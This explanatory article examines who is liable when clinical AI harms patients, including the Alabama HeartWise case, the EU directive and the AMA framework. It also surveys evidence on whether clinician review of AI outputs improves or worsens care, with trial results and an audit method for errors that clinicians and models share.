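In all four rows, liability depends on whether the doctor gave standard care, regardless of the AI's advice. A doctor who wants to avoid lawsuits can therefore use AI to confirm what they would have done anyway and ignore it when it disagrees. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* reports that Price's team advised physicians to learn how much confidence an algorithm's recommendation deserves, and to press for rigorous vetting before a hospital buys an algorithm.

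Medical Economics' *The new malpractice frontier* (2025) notes that the standard of care may come to include AI. If most competent radiologists used a program to look for bleeds, a radiologist who worked without it might have to explain why. An AMA brief on state policy treats liability for using AI and liability for not using it as open questions.

Image-reading software points to a finding instead of recommending a treatment, so a court would ask whether a competent radiologist should have reported that finding. A radiologist who misses an obvious cancer can't be excused because the software missed it too. The same goes for drafted messages. Most physicians in Biro's simulation accepted the reply that missed a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, but an expert witness could still testify that a careful doctor would have recognised the signs.

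Hospitals are usually liable for their employees' negligence. In many states they can also be liable for their own, such as choosing unsafe equipment or failing to maintain it. A patient might cite the Joint Commission's guidance on monitoring AI as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

### Suing the developer

Product liability law makes companies pay for injuries from defective products. A product can be defective in its manufacture, design, or warnings. Patients who sue over medical software face several obstacles.

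American courts have often been reluctant to treat software as a product, though this is changing. A developer can usually meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is supposed to pass on what matters to the patient. It can also argue that the doctor's decision, rather than the software's output, caused the injury. The US Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law blocks many state claims about devices that went through the FDA's most demanding review. This protects few AI developers, because most AI devices reached the market by an easier route.

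The hardest part may be proving the defect. One missed diagnosis doesn't prove it, because software that works exactly as its label states still misses some patients. The patient's lawyers would need results from many other patients to show that the software's sensitivity had fallen below the figure on the label, and the hospital and the developer hold those results.

### A heart screening in Alabama

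The Alabama Supreme Court's May 2023 decision in *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* shows how these rules work when software reports a normal result and the patient dies. The judgment does not describe the software as AI. The software compared test results with protocols that a cardiac screening expert had developed. But the company and the clinic divided the work much as they do with many AI products.

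Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to a clinic in Albertville in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect the previous December, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. Two family doctors owned the clinic, which used a screening program under licence from HeartWise, a company in Texas. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, whose employees entered them into software that marked each result as normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report.

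Sampson's report listed his heart ultrasound as normal. One of the clinic's doctors had also judged his electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to be normal. According to Sampson's mother, a nurse practitioner essentially told him that he had "a clean bill of health". He collapsed and died 17 days later. A private autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle.

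The same doctor testified that a clinic technician had taken the measurements from the ultrasound, that he did not believe HeartWise received the images, and that nobody interpreted them before Sampson died. The clinic had the images but did not have a doctor look at them, and neither did HeartWise, which had the software.

Sampson's widow sued for wrongful death. The trial court ruled for all the defendants without a trial, and the Supreme Court reversed part of that ruling.

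| Allegation | Against | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | HeartWise | Rejected | No evidence that it had performed its own tasks badly |
| Fraud | HeartWise | Revived | Evidence that its website had helped persuade Sampson to go |
| Negligence | Clinic and doctors | Revived | They had never asked the trial court to rule on it |
| Fraud | Clinic | Rejected | No evidence that its sign and brochures changed his decision |

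Under the licence, the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". HeartWise compared its program to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and then interprets. The court largely agreed. It made the doctors responsible for reading scans, diagnosing patients and making any referral to a cardiologist. HeartWise had to supply the software, enter the data correctly and return the report.

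But the licence did not give HeartWise immunity. The Alabama Supreme Court accepted that a material mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient, and it named two mistakes that would be HeartWise's responsibility: entering data wrongly and using inaccurate protocols. Sampson's widow had alleged neither, and had instead accused HeartWise of failing to diagnose her husband, which was the doctors' job. She argued on appeal that the company had designed its program negligently, but she had not said so in her complaint.

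Her own experts also weakened the case against the company. A cardiologist testified that the program suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. He said repeatedly that he was not criticising HeartWise. If he was right, the failure resembles the Royal College of Radiologists' example of staff relying on head-scan software that was not designed for children.

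The fraud allegation survived because HeartWise had advertised more than a screening tool. Its brochure offered to eliminate "months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis" for conditions that included heart disease. One judge dissented on this point because Sampson had written on a clinic form that he heard about it from his sister. A developer can therefore lose some of its contract's protection if the contract describes the product as an aid but the advertising says it provides the answer.

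In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, Bettelheim (2026) writes that the developer in this case was not liable because its licence left final decisions to doctors. This summary omits the revived fraud allegation and overstates the licence's effect. The negligence claim might have gone to trial with a different complaint and an expert who could show that the protocols were wrong. The court also did not decide whether the doctors had been negligent.

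### Easier proof in Europe

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive removes some of these obstacles. It defines software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient has to show a defect, an injury and a causal link, but not that the developer was careless. The developer can also be liable for a defect that a later update introduces.

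The directive lets courts order a developer to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court may presume the defect when the patient shows that it is likely. This would help a patient who suspects that a program has become less accurate but has no access to other patients' results. The developer cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract. The directive covers products, so national law still governs claims that a doctor was negligent.

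### What the American Medical Association wants

The AMA published a liability framework on 29 October 2026. *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) describes it as building on the association's recent guidance on how organisations should use and govern clinical AI. The framework gives physicians, developers and the organisations that deploy AI distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports the AMA's view that nobody should expect physicians to be the safeguard between the AI and the patient, because much of the development and deployment is outside their control.

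*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, in which one party to a contract promises to cover another's losses. If a court orders a developer to pay a patient $1 million, but the hospital has agreed to indemnify the developer, the patient still gets the money, but the hospital pays it. The developer then has less financial reason to fix the product, although no one else can fix it. The clause that the court relied on in HeartWise's licence was different because it divided the medical tasks, not the responsibility for paying damages.

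In November the AMA went further and called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. In its earlier principles, according to Imaging Technology News, it had asked for physicians' liability to be limited and in line with existing legal approaches. The new policy, according to Bettelheim, would require developers to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. It would also hold a hospital, insurer or technology vendor responsible for harm caused by an error in a product it required physicians to use.

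The AMA is also concerned that a system might make a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and that the physician might have no way of knowing. In such cases the AMA wants patients to bring claims against manufacturers and vendors, and possibly against health systems that require the product, instead of suing the physician for malpractice.

The argument is strongest for these hidden inputs, because nobody can reasonably be blamed for missing what they could not see. It is weaker for mandatory tools in general, because a radiologist whose hospital requires them to open the software's reading can usually still look at the scan and disagree.

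The phrase "as intended" could also cause trouble, because developers commonly intend a physician to review the output. If a doctor sends a drafted message after a two-second glance, the developer can argue that this was not the intended use, and the doctor could lose the protection in the cases that worry the AMA's members. If courts instead counted any use for the right kind of patient as intended, the protection would also cover doctors who had stopped checking. In June 2026 the AMA adopted policies meant to ensure that AI supports physicians' judgement without replacing it, and a doctor who keeps the final judgement will find it hard to disclaim all responsibility for it.

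If Alabama had protected Sampson's doctors and left the rest of its law unchanged, his widow would have had only the fraud allegation against HeartWise. The AMA's proposal therefore depends on making developers liable at the same time as it protects physicians, and on insurance to cover that liability.

### Hospitals and device makers

In their comments to the FDA, hospitals say they want developers to do the monitoring because many systems are opaque, which makes flaws hard for hospitals to identify. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, opposes monitoring after sale that adds burdens regardless of a product's actual risk.

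Each group would leave the expensive work of monitoring to someone else. That choice also affects lawsuits, because monitoring produces the evidence a patient needs to prove a defect. If no one measures a program's accuracy, a court may see only one wrong output and one doctor who accepted it, which makes it easier to hold the doctor liable than to prove the program was defective.

Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are concluding that companies are responsible for what their AI systems do, and that "you can't just hold the end user responsible". The Alabama judgment fits that trend only partly, because HeartWise still faced a claim over its advertising but none over its software.

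### Does responsibility make people check?

The traditional argument for malpractice law is that people take more care when they can be held liable for their mistakes. If so, protecting physicians from liability could make them worse at catching AI errors.

Experiments on automation bias give this some support. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had students perform simulated flight tasks with a computer aid that sometimes missed events or gave wrong instructions. Students who expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions than students who were not accountable. Accountability for other aspects of the task did not help in the same way. A hospital that holds doctors to account for how many patients they see should therefore not expect them to catch more errors.

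An earlier study by some of the same researchers was less encouraging. Telling some professional pilots that they would have to account for their performance in a simulator made no clear difference. Pilots who already felt accountable made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people. Doctors are probably more like the pilots than the students, because doctors and pilots have professional duties before any experimenter mentions accountability.

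In these simulations, the participants could check the computer against other instruments. A doctor can similarly check a drafted reply against the patient's message, and might do so more carefully if they could be sued for missing an error. But a nurse can't check a sepsis score whose inputs are hidden, and one doctor can't see a decline spread over thousands of patients, however much they fear a lawsuit. The evidence therefore supports keeping some liability where clinicians can check the AI, and supports the AMA's position where they can't.

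Lawsuits also give doctors weaker feedback than an experimenter who asks for an explanation the same day. In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, which examined New York hospital records from 1984, fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence filed a claim. Suppose a doctor reviews 5,000 AI outputs a year, 100 of them are wrong, and the doctor misses 40. If one missed error in 100 causes a serious injury and 2% of those patients sue, the doctor can expect one such lawsuit every 125 years. A doctor who missed 80 errors a year could expect one every 62 years, so neither would learn much from lawsuits about how many errors they miss. Many doctors fear lawsuits far more than these figures would justify, but that fear can also discourage them from reporting an error they accepted.

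### What mock jurors think of radiologists who disagree with AI

Liability affects which errors doctors try to avoid as well as how hard they try. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) asked more than 1,300 American adults to judge an imaginary radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers varied what they told participants about AI.

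In the brain bleed case, about 56% sided with the patient when the radiologist had worked without AI. The share rose to about 73% when the AI flagged the bleed and the radiologist rejected the finding. When the AI also missed the bleed, the share was about 50%, which was not clearly different from the result without AI. The cancer case showed the same pattern with smaller gaps.

These results give radiologists a reason to act on the software's flags. Suppose it flags 100 scans that a radiologist considers normal, and five of those patients have the disease. A radiologist who dismisses all 100 flags leaves five records showing that the software was right. One who orders more tests for all 100 patients subjects 95 healthy people to needless worry and perhaps a biopsy, but few of them are likely to sue.

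Radiologists have no matching incentive to search for what the software missed. Jurors were, if anything, slightly more lenient when the radiologist and the AI had made the same mistake. Yet the readers in Taib and colleagues' study made these shared mistakes more often when they had the software's help.

When participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms, the share siding with the patient in the brain bleed case fell from about 73% to 49%. A hospital that audits its software can show a jury the software's false alarm rate, which would strengthen the defence of a radiologist who had good reasons for rejecting a flag.

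In an earlier experiment on treatment decisions, *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) asked about 2,000 American adults to judge a physician who accepted or rejected an AI's advice and whose patient was then harmed. When the AI recommended standard care, participants judged the physician less harshly for accepting the advice than for rejecting it. When it recommended unusual care, rejecting the advice gave the physician no similar protection. Lay people seem to give the AI's opinion some weight of its own, whereas in Price's analysis only the standard of care matters.

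Participants in both studies read short descriptions and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, get instructions from a judge and argue with each other. Most malpractice claims never reach a jury, but jurors' attitudes can still affect the doctors involved, because lawyers and insurers settle cases according to what they think a jury would do. Neither experiment included a case in which a doctor harmed a patient by following a false alarm, so it is unclear how strongly jurors' attitudes favour following the software's advice overall.

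## Proposals to strengthen clinician review or do without it

Liability law decides who pays after an AI error injures a patient. Doctors, lawyers and researchers also disagree about how far to rely on clinicians to catch the error before then. Some want hospitals to give clinicians the means to check AI outputs properly. Others want systems that are safe enough without the check. An August 2026 essay in *JAMA* argued that, for some medical tasks, the check is likely to make results worse.

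### A safeguard that shifts responsibility

Toro-Tobon and colleagues, who described a doctor and an AI tool disagreeing over a thyroid nodule, argue that clinician review is not a failsafe and that it moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors. They trace the idea to engineering and see its appeal, because it promises safety while letting hospitals adopt new systems quickly. But it relies on what they call a "fragile assumption", that clinicians who are already short of time and attention can treat patients and also reliably correct a complex system's errors.

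Experiments support the complaint that clinicians do not reliably catch AI errors. In Biro's simulation, for example, physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Whether responsibility shifts from developers to clinicians depends more on local law. In Alabama, a licence that left final decisions to the doctors helped HeartWise defeat a negligence claim, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive does not let developers use contracts to avoid liability to injured patients.

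Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's really in the loop?*, published in *The Lancet*, that review often shrinks to a quick approval and reassures people without protecting them. They attribute this partly to time pressure and automation bias. They also think a single reviewer is badly placed to notice harm to people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. This seems right, since one doctor may see only a few such patients a month.

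They propose treating the AI as one voice in a clinical discussion, giving communities the power to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability to the organisations that design and deploy them. The American Medical Association takes a similar position on liability. The first proposal seems the weakest, since a fluent, confident AI can still persuade the others in the discussion when it is wrong. Community control could work only if communities received figures on how the systems perform.

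Abulibdeh and colleagues also point out that clinicians in many poorer countries have enormous patient loads, so requiring someone to always be available for review may be unrealistic or even add to the risk.

### Four conditions, tried on a discharge summary

Other researchers want to strengthen clinician review. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary in *npj Digital Medicine* by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen. They argue that a clinician's judgement protects patients only if the clinician has knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them, and a practical ability to intervene. They say hospitals should plan for all four from the day they buy a system until they retire it.

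A ward doctor who has to approve an AI-drafted discharge summary needs to know that such tools tend to omit facts more often than they invent them, and which notes the tool has read. If it works from notes signed by midnight, as Stanford's did, it will miss a test result from that morning. The doctor also needs enough time. The earlier example allowed three minutes to correct each draft and six to go through the record. That adds up to 54 minutes for six patients, and a doctor who has only 20 will skip the record.

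Authority means the doctor can discard the draft and write a new summary without having to justify the decision to a manager who tracks use of the tool. The practical ability to intervene depends on the computer system. If the system has already released the draft to the patient's online portal, it may be too late to correct the hospital's copy.

A hospital that goes through the list can see which remedy it needs. A doctor who has no time needs more time rather than more training, but extra time won't help if the doctor doesn't know that the tool stopped processing data at midnight. Even when all four conditions are met, the doctor may still miss errors. General warnings about AI have had mixed results, and a doctor cannot detect a gradual decline in accuracy from their own cases alone.

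In *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, Yu (2026) would add the patient as another check. Patients would have a right to know what AI is doing in their care, to contest it and to reach a human who can change the decision. A patient who knows that software drafted the summary might well notice a missing allergy. Yu accepts that this protection can fail in emergencies, for people who are unconscious or confused, and when there is no reasonable alternative to the AI.

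### A narrow job now, less supervision later

Nicholson Price, the law professor who analysed doctors' liability for following AI advice, doubts that better conditions would be enough. *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025) argues that the idea that the physician is ultimately responsible "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology and practice".

Clinicians miss errors, but relying on them would be a problem even if they didn't, because the right clinician is often not there. In an interview with the University of Michigan Law School, Price gave the example of a tool that does something an ophthalmologist would otherwise do. If an ophthalmologist has to double-check every answer, the tool is useless in a town that has no ophthalmologist.

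For now, Price wants hospitals and regulators to tell clinicians exactly what their role is. Explaining a result kindly to a patient is a different job from verifying that it is correct, and a clinician who has to do both may do neither well. People can also perform some narrow roles reliably. When the head-scan software missed a child's bleed in the Royal College of Radiologists' example, somebody only needed to check that the patient was an adult, not judge the software's accuracy. That check takes a second, and an auditor can verify it.

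The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports that, in the longer term, Price wants regulators to test systems with minimal oversight by clinicians, as tools that could work where medical expertise is scarce. Once a system is in use, experts would examine random samples of its outputs. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that the FDA's August 2026 discussion paper contemplated a related idea, assessing generative AI devices much as physicians are assessed.

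Price gives the example of a program for detecting pneumonia on X-rays that worked well at the hospital where researchers developed it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the hospital instead of the disease. Testing it without clinicians at the first hospital would have produced a high but misleading score. A system that will work unsupervised therefore needs tests at many sites, including poorly equipped ones, followed by checks of large samples.

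The right standard also depends on what patients would get otherwise. In a city with plenty of ophthalmologists, an unsupervised tool should do at least as well as an ophthalmologist who uses it. In a district with none, it may only have to be better than no examination. A regulator could sensibly allow unsupervised use only in the district, though patients there might resent what looks like inferior care.

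### The argument that review makes results worse

Robert Wachter, who suggested that AI tools could test their users, expects the best care to come from physicians aided by AI and calls care by AI alone medicine's "economy class". The *JAMA* essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (2026) takes the opposite view. Its authors are the bioethicist and former White House adviser Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla.

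*Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (epocrates, 2026) describes an argument that generative AI already matches or outperforms physicians at gathering information, diagnosing, choosing tests, prescribing and managing chronic diseases. The argument's proponents say that when AI alone is consistently better than people alone, it is also better than people working with AI. They expect AI's lead to grow as models improve and physicians lose skills. If they are right, requiring a physician to correct the AI at these tasks would tend to harm patients. They make an exception for radiology, where they accept that AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians.

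The argument depends mostly on the claim about people working with AI. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the main evidence for that claim, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. Adding AI improved people's results when they were better than the AI, but when the AI was better, adding people made the results worse than the AI's alone. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies also found that physicians with AI did not outperform the AI by itself.

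This can happen because a reviewer changes correct outputs as well as wrong ones. Call the share of correct outputs that clinicians wrongly change the spoil rate. Review then reduces errors only if:

error rate × catch rate > (1 − error rate) × spoil rate

If an AI is wrong in 10% of cases and clinicians catch half of those errors, they correct 50 outputs in 1,000 cases. Review then does more harm than good if they also wrongly change more than 50 of the 900 correct outputs, or 5.6%. In an interview with Chief Healthcare Executive, Emanuel imagined an AI that is right 99.9% of the time (Southwick, 2026, *Ezekiel Emanuel*). Such a system makes ten errors in 10,000 cases. If clinicians catch five of them, review does more harm than good once they wrongly change more than five of the 9,990 correct outputs, or about one in 2,000. They may catch fewer than half, since AHRQ, the US government's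 agency for research on healthcare quality, warns that clinicians may become less vigilant when a system rarely errs.

In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, doctors who saw the AI's answers ended up right in 31 of the decisions it got wrong. The published figures imply that they were also wrong in about 67 of the decisions it got right, so they would have been more accurate if they had always copied it.

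The effect is real, but the inequality treats every error as equally serious. A reviewer who wrongly changes ten low-stakes recommendations but stops one fatal dose is worth having. Hospitals can also keep wrong changes rare by limiting what the reviewer may change. A pharmacist who checks AI prescriptions only against the patient's allergies and kidney function will rarely replace a correct prescription with a wrong one.

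The essay's comparison with chess has a similar weakness. By 2017, computers alone played better than the best teams of people and computers, but both chess players can see the whole board. In medicine, a nurse may know something the AI doesn't, such as that the patient has stopped taking the tablets, and that information can improve the AI's results even if the AI reasons better than the nurse.

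Two of the essay's four authors have a commercial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual primary care company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

### Trials of doctors, AI and the two together

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence. In late 2023, 50 American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases were adapted from real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have seen them in training. All the physicians could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders marked the same elements of each answer as in the Pakistani trial with planted errors.

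The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain (95% confidence interval −4 to 8 points). GPT-4 by itself had a median score of 92% on the same cases.

The 92% comes from only 18 answers, three for each case, and the confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over physicians working without it runs from 2 to 30 points. The researchers had refined their instructions to the model in advance, while the physicians wrote their own. Eight of the 50 physicians had never used ChatGPT and six had used it once. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026), an article in *BMJ Digital Health & AI*, cites such inexperience as a reason to study retraining as well as replacement. Sánchez notes that the trial did not test why the model's advantage disappeared. Physicians may have asked it poor questions, or dismissed correct suggestions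 that contradicted their first impression.

Most newer studies show AI outperforming doctors. The supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists eight studies, including the 2024 trial, but only three also tested doctors with access to AI. One of the three is *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, in which 92 physicians decided how to treat patients in five written cases. The table shows those three studies and two others.

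| Task | Doctors alone | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, six cases (GPT-4) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Treatment decisions, five cases (GPT-4) | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| Right diagnosis among top ten, 302 published cases (PaLM 2) | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Second opinions at emergency triage, 76 real cases (o1) | 55.3% | Not tested | 67.1% |
| Diagnosis from emergency records, simulated (GPT-4o and o1-preview) | 78.1% | Not tested | 87.8% |

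AI alone has the highest score in every row, but its lead over doctors with AI is 16 points for diagnostic reasoning and less than one point for treatment decisions. Physicians who used GPT-4 for treatment decisions did almost as well as GPT-4 alone, so people don't always make a better AI's results much worse. The last two rows cannot show whether review helps or hurts, because they involved no review.

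Some of the essay's other comparisons are uneven. In one, which used 56 difficult cases, a Microsoft system gave the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians did, but the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet.

All these models are old. Emanuel and colleagues dismiss a meta-analysis of 83 studies that found no clear advantage for AI, because 80 of the studies used older versions of ChatGPT. That is reasonable, since an old model's defeat is weak evidence about a new one. A newer model would presumably win by more where GPT-4 has already won, but it is harder to predict whether doctors would spoil as many of its answers.

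### High scores and healthier patients

Goh and colleagues warn against taking their result as support for AI diagnosis without physician oversight. Clinicians had selected and summarised the facts in each case, and that work is a large part of diagnosis. The cardiologist Eric Topol made a similar objection to the *JAMA* essay, writing that its claim "remains unproven" because the studies did not take place in real practice.

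The emergency study in the table used real patients' records, which partly answers this. But Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, told Narang (2026) that the study validates the model's diagnostic performance and does not mean that "just deploying it makes a difference in patient care".

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji says that hospitals have spent decades improving things that are easy to measure, such as whether staff follow a guideline, and have often found that patients did no better. He cites the Kenyan trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, in which treatment failed about equally often with and without a language model. But reviewers of 2,000 consultations found better treatment plans where clinical officers had the model.

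The trial is less discouraging than that suggests. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinical officers, the researchers estimated five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients with the model, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. They would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on rare events such as deaths.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* also contains some of the best evidence for Emanuel's side. Experts reviewed 1,000 cases in which the model had raised its most serious alert. They rated its output as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 42. Clinical officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts thought the officers' decisions about whether to follow the advice were justified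 in only 284 cases. At least 521 of the other 716 involved advice that was not fully followed, since officers fully followed it in only 195 cases overall. Some officers may have known things about the patient that the record left out, but this is unlikely to explain hundreds of cases.

Every patient in the trial saw a clinical officer, so the trial cannot show what would have happened if the model had acted alone. Emanuel concedes that few studies have tested AI in real clinics, and attributes this to a lack of rules governing liability, regulation and payment. One exception the essay cites is a 2023 randomised trial in which patients with type 2 diabetes adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI. They reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for patients under standard care. Adjusting insulin is a narrow task with a numerical target, so a good result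 there doesn't justify letting a chatbot manage a patient with chest pain without a clinician.

A trial could test the essay's claim directly by randomly assigning patients to receive an AI's decision either immediately or after clinician review, then comparing their health. Routine prescription renewals, which autonomous AI already handles in a Utah pilot programme, might be a suitable place to start. Without such trials, Emanuel and colleagues cannot show that removing review is safe, and hospitals cannot show how much review improves safety.

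### Auditing whether clinician and model fail together

A reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can still help if they are right when it is wrong. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that hospitals measure how often this happens on their own cases before they adopt a language model. The following invented figures show why this matters. In each column the clinician and the model are both right in 900 of 1,000 cases.

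| Per 1,000 cases | Independent errors | Some overlap | Heavy overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician wrong | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Model wrong | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 40 | 80 |
| Clinician's errors that the model could expose | 90 | 60 | 20 |

If the model and the clinician give the same wrong answer whenever both are wrong, independent errors mean that the model disagrees with the clinician in 90 of the 100 cases the clinician gets wrong. With heavy overlap, it disagrees in only 20. The two then agree in 960 of the 1,000 cases, which makes the arrangement look dependable even though 80 of those shared answers are wrong. Accuracy figures alone would not distinguish the columns.

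Software engineers once hoped to make programs safer by having separate teams write versions of the same program, assuming that the versions would fail independently. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions through a million tests each and found that they failed together much more often than that assumption predicted. Some inputs are hard for all teams' programs to handle, and some patients can likewise be hard for both clinicians and AI. For example, lesions that radiologists find difficult on mammograms also tend to be difficult for AI.

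For the audit, clinicians record a diagnosis and plan without seeing the model's answer. The hospital runs a fixed version of the model on the same information and scores both against a reference standard. It then counts how many cases both got right, only the clinician got wrong, only the model got wrong, and both got wrong.

In an example from Amoei and colleagues, only the clinician is wrong in 80 of 1,000 cases, only the model in 60, and both in 15. The clinician's total error rate is therefore 9.5% and the model's is 7.5%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong in 0.095 × 0.075 = 0.71% of cases, or about seven, but the example has 2.1 times that. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital might refuse to adopt a model whose shared errors exceed 1.2 times the independent figure, which would rule out this model.

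That rule looks too strict, because refusing the model over eight extra shared errors would give up a chance to correct many more. The model in the example was right in 80 of the 95 cases that the clinician got wrong. Amoei and colleagues recommend sending every disagreement to a second, independent clinician, which would add 140 reviews here. If that clinician always chose the right answer, only the 15 shared errors would remain, compared with 75 for the model alone and 95 for the original clinician. A second clinician who was right in 80% of the disagreements would leave 43 errors. The second clinician would have to be right in more than 57% of the disagreements to leave fewer errors than the model alone.

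Chanda and colleagues' results suggest that few models would pass. Before the doctors saw any advice, they and the AI were both wrong in 44 of the 736 decisions (6.0%). If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong in about 3.7% of decisions, so the ratio of actual to expected shared errors was 1.6. A limit on the number of shared errors would probably be more useful than a limit on this ratio, especially for dangerous errors. Amoei and colleagues recommend a separate, tighter limit for those.

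The ratio also takes a very large sample to measure. With the error rates in their example, a clinician and a model whose errors were independent would pass the test in only 3% of 1,000-case audits and 60% of 20,000-case audits. If an expert needed 15 minutes to establish the right answer for each case, the larger audit would take 5,000 hours. Most hospitals could not do this alone, and they would have to repeat it after every major update to the model.

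Independence can also disappear once the clinician and the model work together. *From Tool to Teammate* describes a trial of a version of GPT-4 set up to collaborate with doctors on diagnosis. In a later analysis of 58 cases from the trial, which Amoei and colleagues cite, the model gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of cases when it answered second, but in only 3% when it answered first. A model that has read the clinician's opinion therefore often repeats it instead of giving an independent one. Clinicians can also follow the model, as Taib and colleagues' readers may have done when they missed cancers that the software had not marked.

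Amoei and colleagues therefore want clinicians to commit to a judgement in every case before they see the model's, and hospitals to keep counting shared errors after the model is in use. An update could make a model more accurate but less useful as a check. Suppose that in their example a new version is wrong in 50 cases instead of 75, but shares 30 of those errors with the clinician instead of 15. It would expose only 65 of the clinician's 95 errors, down from 80, even though the developer could truthfully report that the model's error rate had fallen by a third.
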